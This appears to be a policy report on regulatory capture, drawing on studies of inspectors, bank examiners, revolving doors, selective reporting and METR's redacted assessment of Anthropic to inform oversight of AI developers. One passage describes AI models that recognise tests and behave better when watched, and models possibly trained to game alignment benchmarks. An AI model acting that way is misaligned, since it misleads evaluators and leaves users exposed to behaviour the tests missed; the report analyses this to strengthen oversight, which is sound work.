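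In some market experiments, players with high status got better deals even though everyone could see that the experimenters had assigned the status at random. In a trust game, one player sends money to another, who decides how much to return. When college students played one, the amount they returned depended partly on how closely they were connected to the sender. In another trust game, players cooperated less when their partners could not see what they did. Similarly, an official might grade a firm more strictly if its staff could never find out who gave the grade.

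Some of these findings are more solid than others. The evidence that people favour their own group comes from several separate experiments, in and out of the laboratory. Kwak also cites an experiment in which Asian-American women's scores on a maths test changed depending on whether the researchers had subtly reminded them of their ethnicity or their gender. Many experiments with subtle reminders of this kind have since failed to replicate, so the case for cultural capture is stronger without this one.

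### What short experiments leave out

None of these experiments followed a real regulator and a real firm over years. The Gujarat trial was the longest, at two years, but it studied private auditors. The Munich sessions took about an hour. Duflo and colleagues warn that the Gujarat results might fade, for instance if the people who repeated the measurements began to collude with the auditors.

Over the years, an official might grow fonder of a developer's team, or she might catch them in one misleading answer and check everything they tell her from then on. Experimenters who introduce two strangers for an afternoon cannot observe either change.

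The laboratory experiments also exclude most of what makes contact useful. Malmendier and Schmidt made sure their gifts carried no information, and Moore and colleagues gave every adviser the same packet about the company. Under those conditions, closeness to a client could distort a judgement but could hardly improve it. Gujarat's auditors also needed little help from the plants, because a visiting college team could repeat their measurements with the same equipment.

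Duflo and colleagues accept that assignments longer than a year may be better for other kinds of audit, such as financial audits, where the auditor has to learn a client's books. Testing an AI model's safeguards is probably more like learning the books than like sampling a chimney. To find out whether familiarity does more harm than good in such work, researchers need to study officials who have known a firm long enough to learn something from it, and they can find those officials in the records of working agencies.

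## Studies of inspectors, examiners and supervisors at work

### What returning inspectors miss

Florida restaurants sometimes get the same hygiene inspector as last time and sometimes a new one. Jin and Lee (2018), in *A Tale of Repetition*, found that a new inspector reported 13–18% more violations than the previous inspector had noted on a second visit. They adjusted for differences in how strict inspectors are and which rules they care about.

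If the previous inspector had listed ten violations, a new inspector would list between 11 and 12. Unless kitchens happened to get dirtier just as inspectors changed, the returning inspector must have overlooked some violations or let them pass. Improvement by the restaurants cannot explain the increase, because a cleaner restaurant would have given the new inspector fewer violations to find.

Jin and Lee think the more likely explanation is that inspectors pay more attention on a first visit. Their related study of Florida's inspections from July 2003 to June 2009, *Inspection Technology, Detection and Compliance*, offers some support for this. After the state introduced a handheld device that reminded inspectors of about 1,000 possible violations, inspectors detected 11% more violations. A reminder does not change how an inspector feels about the owner, so inspectors had probably been forgetting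 to check for some of these violations. But the 11% is an overall effect, so it doesn't show whether the device closed the gap between new and returning inspectors. Inattention would be the better explanation for the gap if the device closed it, while leniency would look more likely if the gap stayed the same.

A checklist costs much less than rotating staff, but it will not help when an inspector sees a problem and decides to say nothing. Jin and Lee's simulations suggest that both training and rotation make a difference.

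Clothing, toy and electronics brands hire auditors to check their suppliers' factories against a code of conduct on matters such as child labour, wages, working hours and fire safety. A larger study, *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016), analysed 16,795 of these audits, which one large auditing company carried out at 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. In 15% of the audits, at least one member of the team had audited the factory before. Those audits recorded 4% fewer violations, or about 6.2 compared with an average of 6.5.

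Short and colleagues compared each factory with itself over time. The auditing company said it assigned auditors mainly by language and availability, so it probably was not sending familiar auditors to factories that were already improving. The researchers also adjusted for the number of earlier audits, which mattered much more than familiarity. By its fourth audit, a factory had 2.8 fewer violations on average than at its first, whether or not anyone on the team had been there before. Much of that drop is probably real improvement, although factories may also have learned what to hide, and an announced audit gives them several weeks to prepare. Without adjusting for earlier audits, a researcher who compared a returning auditor's fourth report with the first would find a drop about ten times as large as the one that Short and colleagues link to familiarity.

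The effect is also small compared with others in the same data. Auditors recorded 8% fewer violations when the supplier or its agent paid for the audit. Teams that included a woman recorded 6–7% more violations than all-male teams.

Familiarity may have a larger effect than the study could measure, because a team counted as familiar if even one member had been to the factory before, and visits before 2004 did not count. The study also counted all violations equally, whether a blocked emergency exit or an inadequate first-aid kit, so its results do not show whether the 0.3 missing violations were important.

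Short and colleagues also could not tell why returning auditors recorded less. An auditor may concentrate on the problems she wrote up last time and miss new ones, or she may have come to see things as the factory's managers do. Several managers interviewed at audit companies said that sending the same people back could make an audit quicker, because they already knew the site and its staff. A quicker audit could easily find less, even if the auditor doesn't particularly like anyone at the factory.

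Better judgement does not seem to explain why auditors recorded fewer violations at familiar factories. Short and colleagues cite Eugene Bardach and Robert Kagan, who argued in 1982 that new inspectors go by the book because they know too little about an industry to tell which violations are dangerous, while experienced inspectors are more willing to leave out the trivial ones. If this explained the drop, auditors with more years in the job should have recorded fewer violations too. They recorded more, although each extra year added less than the one before. Auditors with more training also recorded more.

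In this sample, expertise made auditors stricter, while knowing the factory made them slightly less strict. If the same is true of AI, an oversight body could build expertise without keeping the same people assigned to the same company. But it may not be true of AI, because other studies that Short and colleagues cite found that government inspectors became less strict with experience.

### Two examiners for the same bank

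Banks sometimes fail, so researchers can see which of two examiners judged them better.

Many US banks have a state charter and both a state and a federal supervisor. After a 1994 law meant to reduce paperwork, the two supervisors took turns examining most of the smaller state-chartered banks in good condition, every 12 or 18 months. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) used the examinations from 1996 to 2010 to compare how the two supervisors rated the same bank. Banks could not choose which supervisor came next, and there was no reason for a bank to be in worse shape when it was the federal supervisor's turn.

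Examiners gave each bank an overall rating from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). Federal examiners issued 62% of all downgrades and 69% of downgrades to a 3 or worse. State examiners issued 55% of the upgrades, partly reversing the federal downgrades. Federal and state examiners differed most in their ratings of a bank's management, where examiners probably have the most discretion.

What happened to the banks suggests that the federal examiners were not simply too harsh. The gap between federal and state ratings was about 40% wider in states where the bank failure rate was one standard deviation higher. Banks that federal examiners had rated more harshly than state examiners were also more likely to become "problem banks" later, and the likelihood was 40% higher when the gap was one standard deviation wider. Banks' lending grew no more slowly when the federal supervisor was in charge, so the tougher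 approach did not appear to restrict credit, at least in the short run.

This evidence has weaknesses. A problem bank is one that regulators have rated 4 or 5, so that outcome partly reflects the same agencies' judgement. Failures are better evidence, but a bad local economy could have caused both the failures and the leniency. Agarwal and colleagues accept that they would need further assumptions to show cause and effect.

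The most important reason the state examiners were softer seems to have been concern for the local economy. They were apparently reluctant to crack down on a bank when doing so might lead to fewer local jobs and loans. The gap was about 50% wider when a state's unemployment rate was one standard deviation higher, and it also widened when house prices did badly. It was narrower in states that spent more of their budget on training or had a larger share of experienced examiners.

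In the first version, Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2012) wrote that regulatory capture could explain some of the differences between states. In the 2013 version, they found no support for corruption, which they defined as examiners going easy on banks for their own benefit. Measures of corruption in state government were unrelated to the gap. However, state examiners were particularly lenient towards large banks, which pay larger fees to the state agencies. Agarwal and colleagues point out that large banks also employ more people and are harder to understand, so this result fits several explanations.

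The study provides little evidence about personal trust because it compares agencies, not individual examiners. Both agencies kept returning to the same banks, and the data do not show how well any examiner knew the managers. The study does show that an examiner can become lenient because of the agency she works for, without being friendly with anyone at the bank. An examiner who spares a bank to protect local jobs may think she is serving the public interest. Governments that hope AI companies will bring jobs and investment could face similar pressure.

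### Future employers

Officials may also be lenient because they hope for a job in the industry. Former staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the main US regulator of financial markets, must file a notice when they plan to represent a company before the agency. The Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, counted 789 of these notices in five years, some filed within days of leaving the SEC, according to Chicago Booth's *Should we stop revolving door*. The count shows that moves into industry are common, but not that anyone favoured a future employer. To test that, researchers need records of each official's decisions and next employer.

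An examiner at the US Patent and Trademark Office decides whether an invention deserves a patent, usually after corresponding with the law firm that applied for it. In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture*, Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018) linked these decisions to the examiners' later careers. According to *Granted patents a result of revolving door*, a summary by the patent firm Boult, their data covered more than 10,000 examiners and over a million applications, and about 1,000 of the examiners left to join law firms.

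Examiners granted significantly more patents to the firms that later hired them. The extra patents made broader claims and were of lower quality than the others, judging by how often later patents cited them. Citations are a rough measure of quality, but examiners do not control them when they make the decision. An examiner who understands a firm's applications unusually well might recognise good ones more often and, for the same reason, end up working there, but then the extra patents should have been at least as good as the others.

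Two other findings suggest that jobs mattered more than friendship. The examiners were also lenient towards firms that might have hired them but did not, and the effect was strongest in years when firms were hiring, whereas liking for a firm's lawyers would not normally fade during a recession. The evidence on prospective employers is less direct because Tabakovic and Wollmann did not know where examiners had applied and inferred the likely firms from location, as they explained in an earlier draft, *Effects of Regulatory Capture* (2017).

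The patent study is therefore some of the best evidence for materialist capture, although it does not show that the law firms deliberately sought this treatment. It is weaker evidence for relational capture. An examiner who hopes for a job at a firm may also know and like people there, but the pattern of her decisions follows the job market.

The prospect of a future job can also make regulators tougher. Ed deHaan and co-authors (2015) found that SEC lawyers' later jobs at law firms were associated with tougher enforcement while they were at the agency. A likely reason is that law firms want people who are good at enforcement cases, and lawyers can show that skill by pursuing cases hard. Patent examiners have a different incentive, because approving a weak patent saves a the firm work, while dropping a strong case does little to show an SEC lawyer's skill. A weakness of this kind of study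 is that able lawyers may both win more cases and get better jobs, in which case the prospect of a job did not make them tougher.

The bank study's findings are similar to deHaan's. Agarwal and colleagues collected state examiners' CVs from a networking website and counted how many had later found jobs in finance. States where more examiners had moved to finance were less lenient, which the researchers took as a sign that those states had better examiners. Their count might have been different if they could also have traced examiners who do not put their CVs online.

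*The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025), an article on Columbia Law School's CLS Blue Sky Blog, finds that researchers' verdicts on the revolving door vary with the agency or department they study, so evidence from one agency cannot settle the question for another. The effects may also vary by job within the SEC. The article cites Randall and Thomas, who contend that division heads who move in and out of the SEC may expose it to cultural biases.

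AI developers' hiring preferences may strongly affect how an oversight body's testers do their work. An ambitious tester has a reason to look hard for serious flaws in models if developers want to hire people who have found them, but a reason to be agreeable if they want people who are easy to deal with and know whom to call in government. Testers can learn what developers want by watching who gets hired.

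### Supervisors who identify with the industry

Officials may also arrive from the industry already seeing themselves as part of it. About half the supervisors at the Netherlands' two financial supervisors, the central bank and the markets authority, came from the financial industry, according to Veltrop and de Haan (2014), in *I just cannot get you out of my head*. They sent an anonymous survey to all supervisory staff at both institutions and analysed 254 responses. They do not report a response rate, so it's hard to know how typical the respondents were.

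The survey asked supervisors how far they agreed with statements such as "when I talk about the financial sector, I usually say 'we' rather than 'they'". This is close to a direct measure of the attitude Kwak inferred from the bank regulator's remark "I'm one of you". On a scale from 1 to 7, supervisors' identification with the financial sector averaged 3.2, compared with 4.5 for their profession and 4.8 for their own institution. Most respondents evidently did not think of themselves first as members of the financial sector.

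Supervisors who had worked in finance for longer identified with it somewhat more. About six extra years in finance went with an increase of about 0.18 points on the seven-point scale (a standardised effect of 0.18). This supports the idea that people bring an industry's identity with them, but years in finance explained only about 4% of the differences between supervisors.

Veltrop and de Haan then tested whether supervisors who identified more with the sector performed worse. They describe the effect as negative but report it as .18 in the text and −0.17 in the table. A negative effect fits their argument and later results. An effect of −0.17 means that a supervisor who identified with the sector one standard deviation more than a colleague rated her own performance about 0.12 points lower on the seven-point scale.

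This effect appears only after a statistical adjustment. The simple correlation between identification with the sector and self-rated performance was −0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero with 254 people. Among supervisors with similar levels of professional identification, however, those who identified more with the sector rated their performance lower. The raw data hide this because supervisors who identified with the sector also tended to identify with their profession, which was associated with higher ratings and roughly offset the lower ones. The adjustment is reasonable, but with a raw correlation near zero, nobody could expect to find worse performers just by picking out the supervisors who identify with the sector.

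Professional identity also seemed to offer some protection. Among supervisors who identified only weakly with their profession, those who identified more with the sector reported clearly worse performance, but identifying with the sector made almost no difference among those with a strong professional identity. Veltrop and de Haan therefore recommend introductory courses and professional groups for supervisors. That would be easier than trying to stop them from talking to banks, although the survey cannot show that a course would produce the kind of commitment that strongly identified supervisors already had.

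The most serious weakness is that Veltrop and de Haan did not measure leniency. They measured performance by asking supervisors how their boss would rate them on statements such as "adequately completes assigned duties". They had no bank ratings, fines or inspection findings to show whether anyone had gone easy on a bank. A supervisor who completes every duty on time could still be too lenient, and a boss who shares her outlook might rate her highly for it. Scores averaged 6.1 out of 7 and correlated only weakly (0.17) with supervisors' formal yearly evaluations. The survey shows only that supervisors who identify more with the industry tend to have a slightly worse opinion of their own work, although the paper's subtitle refers to "regulatory capture".

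The survey also ran only once, so causation could run in the other direction. A supervisor who struggles in the job may grow fonder of the industry she left.

Veltrop and de Haan argue that rotating supervisors would achieve little because, they write, time at the supervisory agency did not affect identification with the sector. But their table shows that supervisors who had served longer identified with the sector slightly more, with a statistically significant effect of 0.14. That is what one would expect if officials gradually absorb the outlook of the firms they supervise. It is not evidence for rotation, though, because the survey did not record how long anyone had supervised the same bank.

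*In and Out of the Revolving Door* (1992), Toni Makkai and John Braithwaite's study of Australian nursing-home inspectors, found that identifying with the industry, sympathising with its problems and lacking toughness were separate attitudes. An inspector could therefore identify with the industry and still be strict about the standard of care.

Decisions are better evidence than attitudes. Veltrop and de Haan cite a study by the political scientist Jeffrey Cohen of votes at the Federal Communications Commission, the US regulator of broadcasting and telephones, between 1955 and 1974. Commissioners who had worked in the industry supported its interests more than other commissioners did. This is consistent with the Dutch survey, but the commissioners were political appointees, and presidents who favoured the industry may have chosen people from it for that reason.

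### What closer supervision achieves

Evidence from banking suggests that firms behave better under closer supervision. One might expect the opposite if contact with a firm mainly made officials softer. Under US rules, banks below a certain size ($500 million in assets from 2007) could go 18 months between examinations instead of 12. Marcelo Rezende and Jason Wu compared banks on either side of the size limit, which were otherwise much alike, and found that those examined more often had fewer bad loans and higher profits.

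Supervisors in each Federal Reserve district devote more attention to the largest banks there, so a bank that ranks near the top in one district may get more attention than a bank of the same size that ranks lower in another. Beverly Hirtle, Anna Kovner and Matthew Plosser used this difference to study the effects of supervision. Banks that received more attention because of their rank held safer loans, but they did not grow more slowly or earn less.

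These studies do not isolate the effect of familiarity. More supervision means more checking as well as more contact, and the checking may have helped while the contact did some harm. But more frequent examinations almost inevitably bring a bank's managers into more contact with examiners. If that contact made examiners more lenient, the effect was evidently too small to cancel out the benefit of more checking.

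A cooperative relationship may help too. In another study of thousands of supply-chain audits, Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016) found that working conditions improved more when the monitoring programme signalled a cooperative approach and when the auditors were highly trained, especially when both were true. Friendlier auditors writing less down might explain some of the apparent improvement, but probably not all of it, because highly trained auditors recorded more violations than others in the researchers' other study. The result fits Ayres and Braithwaite's case for starting with persuasion.

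Agarwal and colleagues tested what happens when supervision becomes less close. State and federal supervisors had both overseen each bank continuously. When they began taking turns, the tougher federal examiners came only half as often. They followed banks for two years before and after the change and compared them with similar banks and savings institutions whose supervision had stayed the same. The banks with alternating supervisors received better ratings, held slightly less capital and reported fewer bad loans.

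Agarwal and colleagues conclude that supervision had become laxer, even though the banks looked healthier on paper. Part of their evidence comes from similar banks that federal and state supervisors took turns examining. These banks reported more overdue loans and held more capital during the federal supervisor's turn. A change of examiner does not make borrowers fall behind, so the federal supervisor was probably making banks admit to problems they already had. Some banks began adjusting their figures in the six months before the federal examiners were due. Anyone who relied on the banks' own reports would therefore have thought them healthier under the more lenient state supervisor.

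## Comparing what firms report with what independent checks find

To measure how much a firm leaves out of its reports, researchers need a second account that covers the same facts and that the firm did not control. They have found such pairs of accounts for drugs and bank loans, and a few now exist for AI models.

### Antidepressant trials

A company that wants to sell a drug in the United States must tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about its trials in advance, including which outcome it will judge the drug by, and later hand over the results, good or bad. Doctors mostly see only the trials published in medical journals. Turner and colleagues (2008), in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, obtained the FDA's reviews of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, with 12,564 patients, and searched the journals for each trial.

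The FDA judged 38 of the trials favourable, and journals published 37 of them. Of the 36 trials that the FDA judged unfavourable or questionable, 22 were never published, 11 were published as if they were favourable, and 3 were published as unfavourable. As a result, 94% of the 51 published trials appeared favourable, although the FDA had judged only 51% of all 74 trials favourable.

All 12 drugs still beat a placebo on the FDA's figures, but the journals exaggerated their benefit by 32% on average, and by between 11% and 69% for individual drugs. The size of the benefit matters to a patient weighing it against the side effects.

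Turner and colleagues could not tell whether companies and researchers had failed to submit the missing trials or journals had rejected them. The FDA's reviewers were better informed than the doctors because they had all the trials. An oversight body that sees only the test results a developer chooses to share is in the same position as the doctors.

### Banks that estimated their own risk

Legal powers do not always solve the problem. From 2007, German banks could use their own statistical models, once supervisors had approved them, to estimate how likely each borrower was to default. A lower estimate meant the bank needed less capital. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2022) checked these estimates against whether borrowers later defaulted.

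Banks switched to the models one group of loans at a time, so for several years the same bank had some loans under its own model and others under the older fixed rules. This let the researchers separate the effect of the models from that of the financial crisis, which hurt both groups of loans. In a 2016 version of the study, they found that the banks underestimated default rates by 0.5 to 1 percentage points, so if a bank predicted that 1.5% of its borrowers would default, the true figure would be 2% to 2.5%. Loans made under the models also defaulted more often than the others, although the banks held less capital against them.

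Banks also charged higher interest on these loans, which suggests that they knew about the extra risk but left it out of the figures they gave their supervisors. Underreporting was worse at banks that had more to gain from it. This is fairly strong evidence of strategic behaviour, though it doesn't show that any particular employee lied, because the people who set a bank's interest rates may not be the ones who build its regulatory models.

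### What METR saw at Anthropic

No public register lists the tests that AI developers run, so nobody can count the missing ones as Turner and colleagues did. The nearest equivalent is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, wanted to know how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. The question matters because faster improvement leaves less time to find the models' faults.

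In August 2026, Anthropic reported publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Its safety policy treats a doubling as a warning threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public report with a private version that METR read. In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and said it was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97.

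The public sentence was accurate, but it would also have been accurate if the figure had been 1.2. Milgrom's sceptical reader, who assumes the worst that a vague statement allows, would have guessed a figure just below 2 and been right. Most readers are probably less suspicious. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". But according to SiliconANGLE, the public report also said that Anthropic was less confident than before that it was under the threshold.

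In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed the warning threshold already.

METR put the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff into Anthropic from August 12 to October 29 to make its own assessment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. They guessed that AI accounted for about 80%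 of the speed-up.

Some of the difference between August and November may be real, because Anthropic had another three months to speed up. But the private figure of 1.97 suggests that much of the speedup had already happened by August.

In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could argue that there had been one jump and otherwise no change in pace. That argument fails once Anthropic's data on its unreleased models is included. An outsider could therefore have analysed the public data correctly and still got the trend wrong.

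### Who set the terms

METR controlled its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could decline individual requests for data and redact anything not already public. METR could say when Anthropic had redacted something and whether a finding depended on the missing material. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

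Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. That reason is plausible, but readers cannot judge whether it justifies each redaction.

Readers can follow the benchmark part of the argument. Anthropic combines the results of many tests into a single score, using its own version of an index from the research group Epoch AI. METR estimated that this score had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The interval covers uncertainty in each model's score but not the choice of which models to include. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and adding models from other developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. Readers can see how uncertain the figure is, but they cannot retest the unreleased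 models. METR did not test them either, because it worked from Anthropic's records and interviews and never asked to try them.

The public has to take some of METR's conclusions on trust. Cotra (2026) notes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for thinking that AI now causes most of the speed-up. Cotra works at METR but did not see the unredacted report, so even a colleague of the evaluators could not check them. METR wrote that the public had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

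In late November, a committee of the UK House of Commons asked Anthropic about the redactions. White (2026), the company's head for the UK and Ireland, replied on December 4 that Anthropic could not give the committee the unredacted report, and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". White also wrote that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions.

METR's better-known work on "time horizons" estimates how long a task AI models can complete. It is easier to check because METR publishes the data. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) reproduced METR's chart from those data, fitted different statistical models and criticised the original. Nobody can run the same kind of check on the November findings that rest on redacted evidence.

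The arrangement also put METR close to the company. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave the six employees company equipment and workspace. Banks similarly provide workspace for their examiners. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially. That rules out some material incentives but not rapport. One member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and METR had a colleague with no conflict of interest review that person's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access in future if it criticised redactions.

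METR (2026) concluded in May that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its claims about automated research, and Anthropic gave METR more access afterwards. This is one evaluator and one company, but METR's closeness to Anthropic gave it evidence it could not have got elsewhere, and it still published findings less favourable to Anthropic than the company's own.

### One model, two scores

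The same model can get different scores on the same test, depending on the setup. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test made up of unfamiliar interactive puzzles. It scored 100% in a setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% in the standard setup, according to ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, as quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

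ARC Prize verified the perfect score, but which company appears to be ahead depends on the setup. Mowshowitz reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup. That is below Astra's score on the adapted setup but above its score on the standard one. A fair comparison would use either the standard setup for both models or an equally well-adapted one for each.

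Which score is more useful depends on the question. An official who wants to know whether a model could help with a cyberattack should look at the higher score, because attackers will also adapt their tools to the model. If she is judging a safeguard, though, a setup the developer has tuned may show it at its best, and she needs to know how well it works when someone else chooses the conditions.

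The gap is harder to explain in an older case. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved just over 25% of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems compiled by Epoch AI. When Epoch tested the released version in April 2025, the model solved about 10%. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used more computing power and different software around the model. Epoch and OpenAI had also used different sets of problems. ARC Prize said that the released o3 was not the same model as the one it had tested in December. OpenAI's original chart had also shown a score close to Epoch's, from a run with less computing power.

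That gap could arise without anyone making up a number, but people who remembered only the 25% expected too much of the product. Epoch was also not fully independent of OpenAI, which had paid for FrontierMath and had access to most of its problems. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known this.

### Models that recognise a test

The model itself can also create a gap, even if the developer's staff do nothing to cause one. Some models can sometimes detect that they are being tested, and may behave better when they do. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation of its case that this awareness may be more common than the company believes.

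Suppose a model refuses 99% of harmful requests when it recognises a test and 90% when it does not, and that it recognises four tests in five. Testers will measure a refusal rate of about 97%. In real use, if the model never mistakes a user for a tester, it will refuse only 90%, so it will comply with harmful requests more than three times as often as the tests suggested. Running more tests of the same kind would make the 97% estimate more precise but bring it no closer to the 90% rate in real use.

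This weakens developer demonstrations in particular, because the developer is likely to pick tests that resemble those it used during training. Cotra (2026) says in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is hard to tell whether companies' training has simply taught models to game the alignment benchmarks the companies report. Outside evaluators can write less familiar tests, but a model may recognise those too. An official could rightly have complete trust in the honesty of the people presenting a demonstration and still come away with the wrong idea of the model.

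### Deception, selection and method

A gap between a firm's figure and an outsider's therefore does not show that the firm lied. Deception means stating what one knows to be false, or arranging the evidence so that others will believe it. The German banks come closest to this, because their interest rates reflected risks that their regulatory estimates left out. The antidepressant literature mostly shows selective publication, which can be honest, since a researcher may put a disappointing trial aside because it seems uninteresting. The 11 unfavourable trials that were presented as favourable are harder to excuse. The FrontierMath and ARC-AGI-3 gaps come mainly from differences in method, though in o3's case the model had also changed.

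Anthropic chose the wording "not yet by a factor of 2", but nothing in METR's public findings shows that the company meant to mislead. A company that wanted to hide the private version would hardly have given it to an evaluator that was free to say the public version was less informative.

Firms can also be sincerely wrong. METR (2025) ran an experiment in which experienced software developers did some tasks with AI tools and some without. The tools made them 19% slower, but they thought they had been faster. The experiment used early 2025 tools, so it is weak evidence about today's models, but it does show that people can misjudge their own speed. METR criticized Anthropic's February report partly for relying on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions. Anthropic's staff may have answered it in good faith and still been of little help in estimating the risk.

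When a company's results differ from those of an independent check, the remedy depends on the cause. If the company reported selectively, an official can demand every result. If the methods differed, the official can ask for the setup and rerun the test. Neither step will correct a sincere error that runs through all of the company's data; finding that error takes a different kind of measurement. Personal trust helps least with this last problem, because someone who is honestly mistaken sounds as sincere as someone who is right.

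### When the outside check agreed

Outside checks often support the developer. In 2025 Anthropic argued that the risk of sabotage by its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models was very low but not negligible. METR (2025) reviewed both the redacted and unredacted drafts of the argument. It agreed about the level of risk but disputed parts of the reasoning, and it judged the redactions justified on balance. This gave readers of the public version some assurance that the hidden passages did not reverse the conclusion.

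Redactions also mattered little in a larger exercise, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR assess the risk from AI agents working inside the companies. METR said that, apart from exceptions the report notes, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. Companies can therefore give access without redacting as heavily as in November, though the November redactions concerned research methods, which companies have more commercial reason to protect.

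Agreement between a firm's report and an independent check is stronger evidence when the check could easily have contradicted the report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on Anthropic's internal report, so the reviewers had no other data that might have contradicted it. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. METR's reassuring 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 relied partly on OpenAI's answers to a checklist. If one of those answers had been wrong, METR's tests might not have revealed it.

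## What official inquiries found after regulatory failures

When a regulator fails badly enough, investigators can read its emails and question its staff. They can learn things that inspection records leave out, such as who stopped being invited to a meeting, or what a manager told an examiner who would not drop a finding. Inquiries in banking, aviation, nuclear power and medicine have produced such evidence.

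### Deference at the New York Fed

The Federal Reserve Bank of New York supervises some of the largest US banks. In 2009, after the financial crisis, its president asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to find out what had gone wrong with its supervision. According to ProPublica, Beim interviewed dozens of employees and concluded that the biggest obstacle was the New York Fed's culture. He found that examiners were too deferential to the banks and afraid to contradict their bosses, who weakened the examiners' findings by pushing for consensus. One employee said they saw capture set in within three weeks of starting the job.

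Deference to bosses can weaken a finding even if nobody involved is fond of the bank. If a harsh finding has to get past five colleagues, and each has a one in five chance of softening it, it will survive intact only about a third of the time. People have less reason to object to a mild finding, so seeking consensus tends to make findings milder.

Beim urged the New York Fed to hire expert examiners who were not afraid to speak up. Carmen Segarra, a lawyer, was among those hired as a result, and she worked inside Goldman Sachs from November 2011 to May 2012. She secretly recorded about 46 hours of conversations, and ProPublica and the radio programme This American Life published extracts in September 2014.

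Segarra's main dispute with her managers was over conflicts of interest. The Fed expected Goldman to have a company-wide policy on them, according to a ProPublica passage quoted in Phawker's *The Edward Snowden Of Wall Street Has Arrived*. Goldman had various policies, but Segarra concluded they fell short. Her boss repeatedly tried to get her to back down, according to ThinkAdvisor's *'Regulatory Capture' by Wall Street Caught on Tape?* (2014). The New York Fed dismissed her after seven months and told ProPublica that its decision was "based entirely on performance grounds", in a statement PBS reprinted. Segarra sued, but a federal judge dismissed the case on legal grounds in 2014, so no court decided why she had lost her job.

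The recordings also cover a complicated deal between Goldman and the Spanish bank Santander, apparently meant to make Santander's capital look stronger. According to Naked Capitalism (2014), the deal documents required Goldman to notify the Fed before closing and to get a "no objection", but the deal had already closed. One official called it "legal but shady", according to WILL's *Former Fed Bank Examiner Says Secret Tapes Show Fed Leniency*. After the examiners met Goldman about the deal, one worried that criticism would put the bank on the defensive and discourage it from disclosing such things in future.

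That examiner may not have liked anyone at Goldman. A regulator that depends on a bank to volunteer information has a reason to treat it gently, which can look like friendship from outside. The Fed also had limited grounds for stopping a legal transaction.

Segarra chose when to record, and journalists chose extracts from the 46 hours of recordings, so what listeners heard had been selected twice. Her colleagues had more experience of the bank and may sometimes have been right. But her account matches what other employees had told Beim two years earlier, before she joined.

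In November 2014, the Federal Reserve announced reviews of whether its senior officials were hearing examiners' dissenting views. The Fed's board in Washington was also taking over more decisions about the largest banks. Beim had recommended hiring outspoken people, but Segarra's case shows that managers can still overrule or dismiss them.

### Boeing employees acting for the regulator

Two new Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. In both crashes, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS, a flight control system that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on only one of the plane's two sensors that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air.

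The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the Boeing 737 MAX in 2017, but Boeing employees did much of the checking. US law has long let the FAA delegate certification work to manufacturers' staff, who act for the agency while the manufacturer pays them. An FAA office of a few dozen people oversaw about 1,500 people doing this work at Boeing. The FAA's acting head told the Senate in 2019 that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion to do all the certification work itself.

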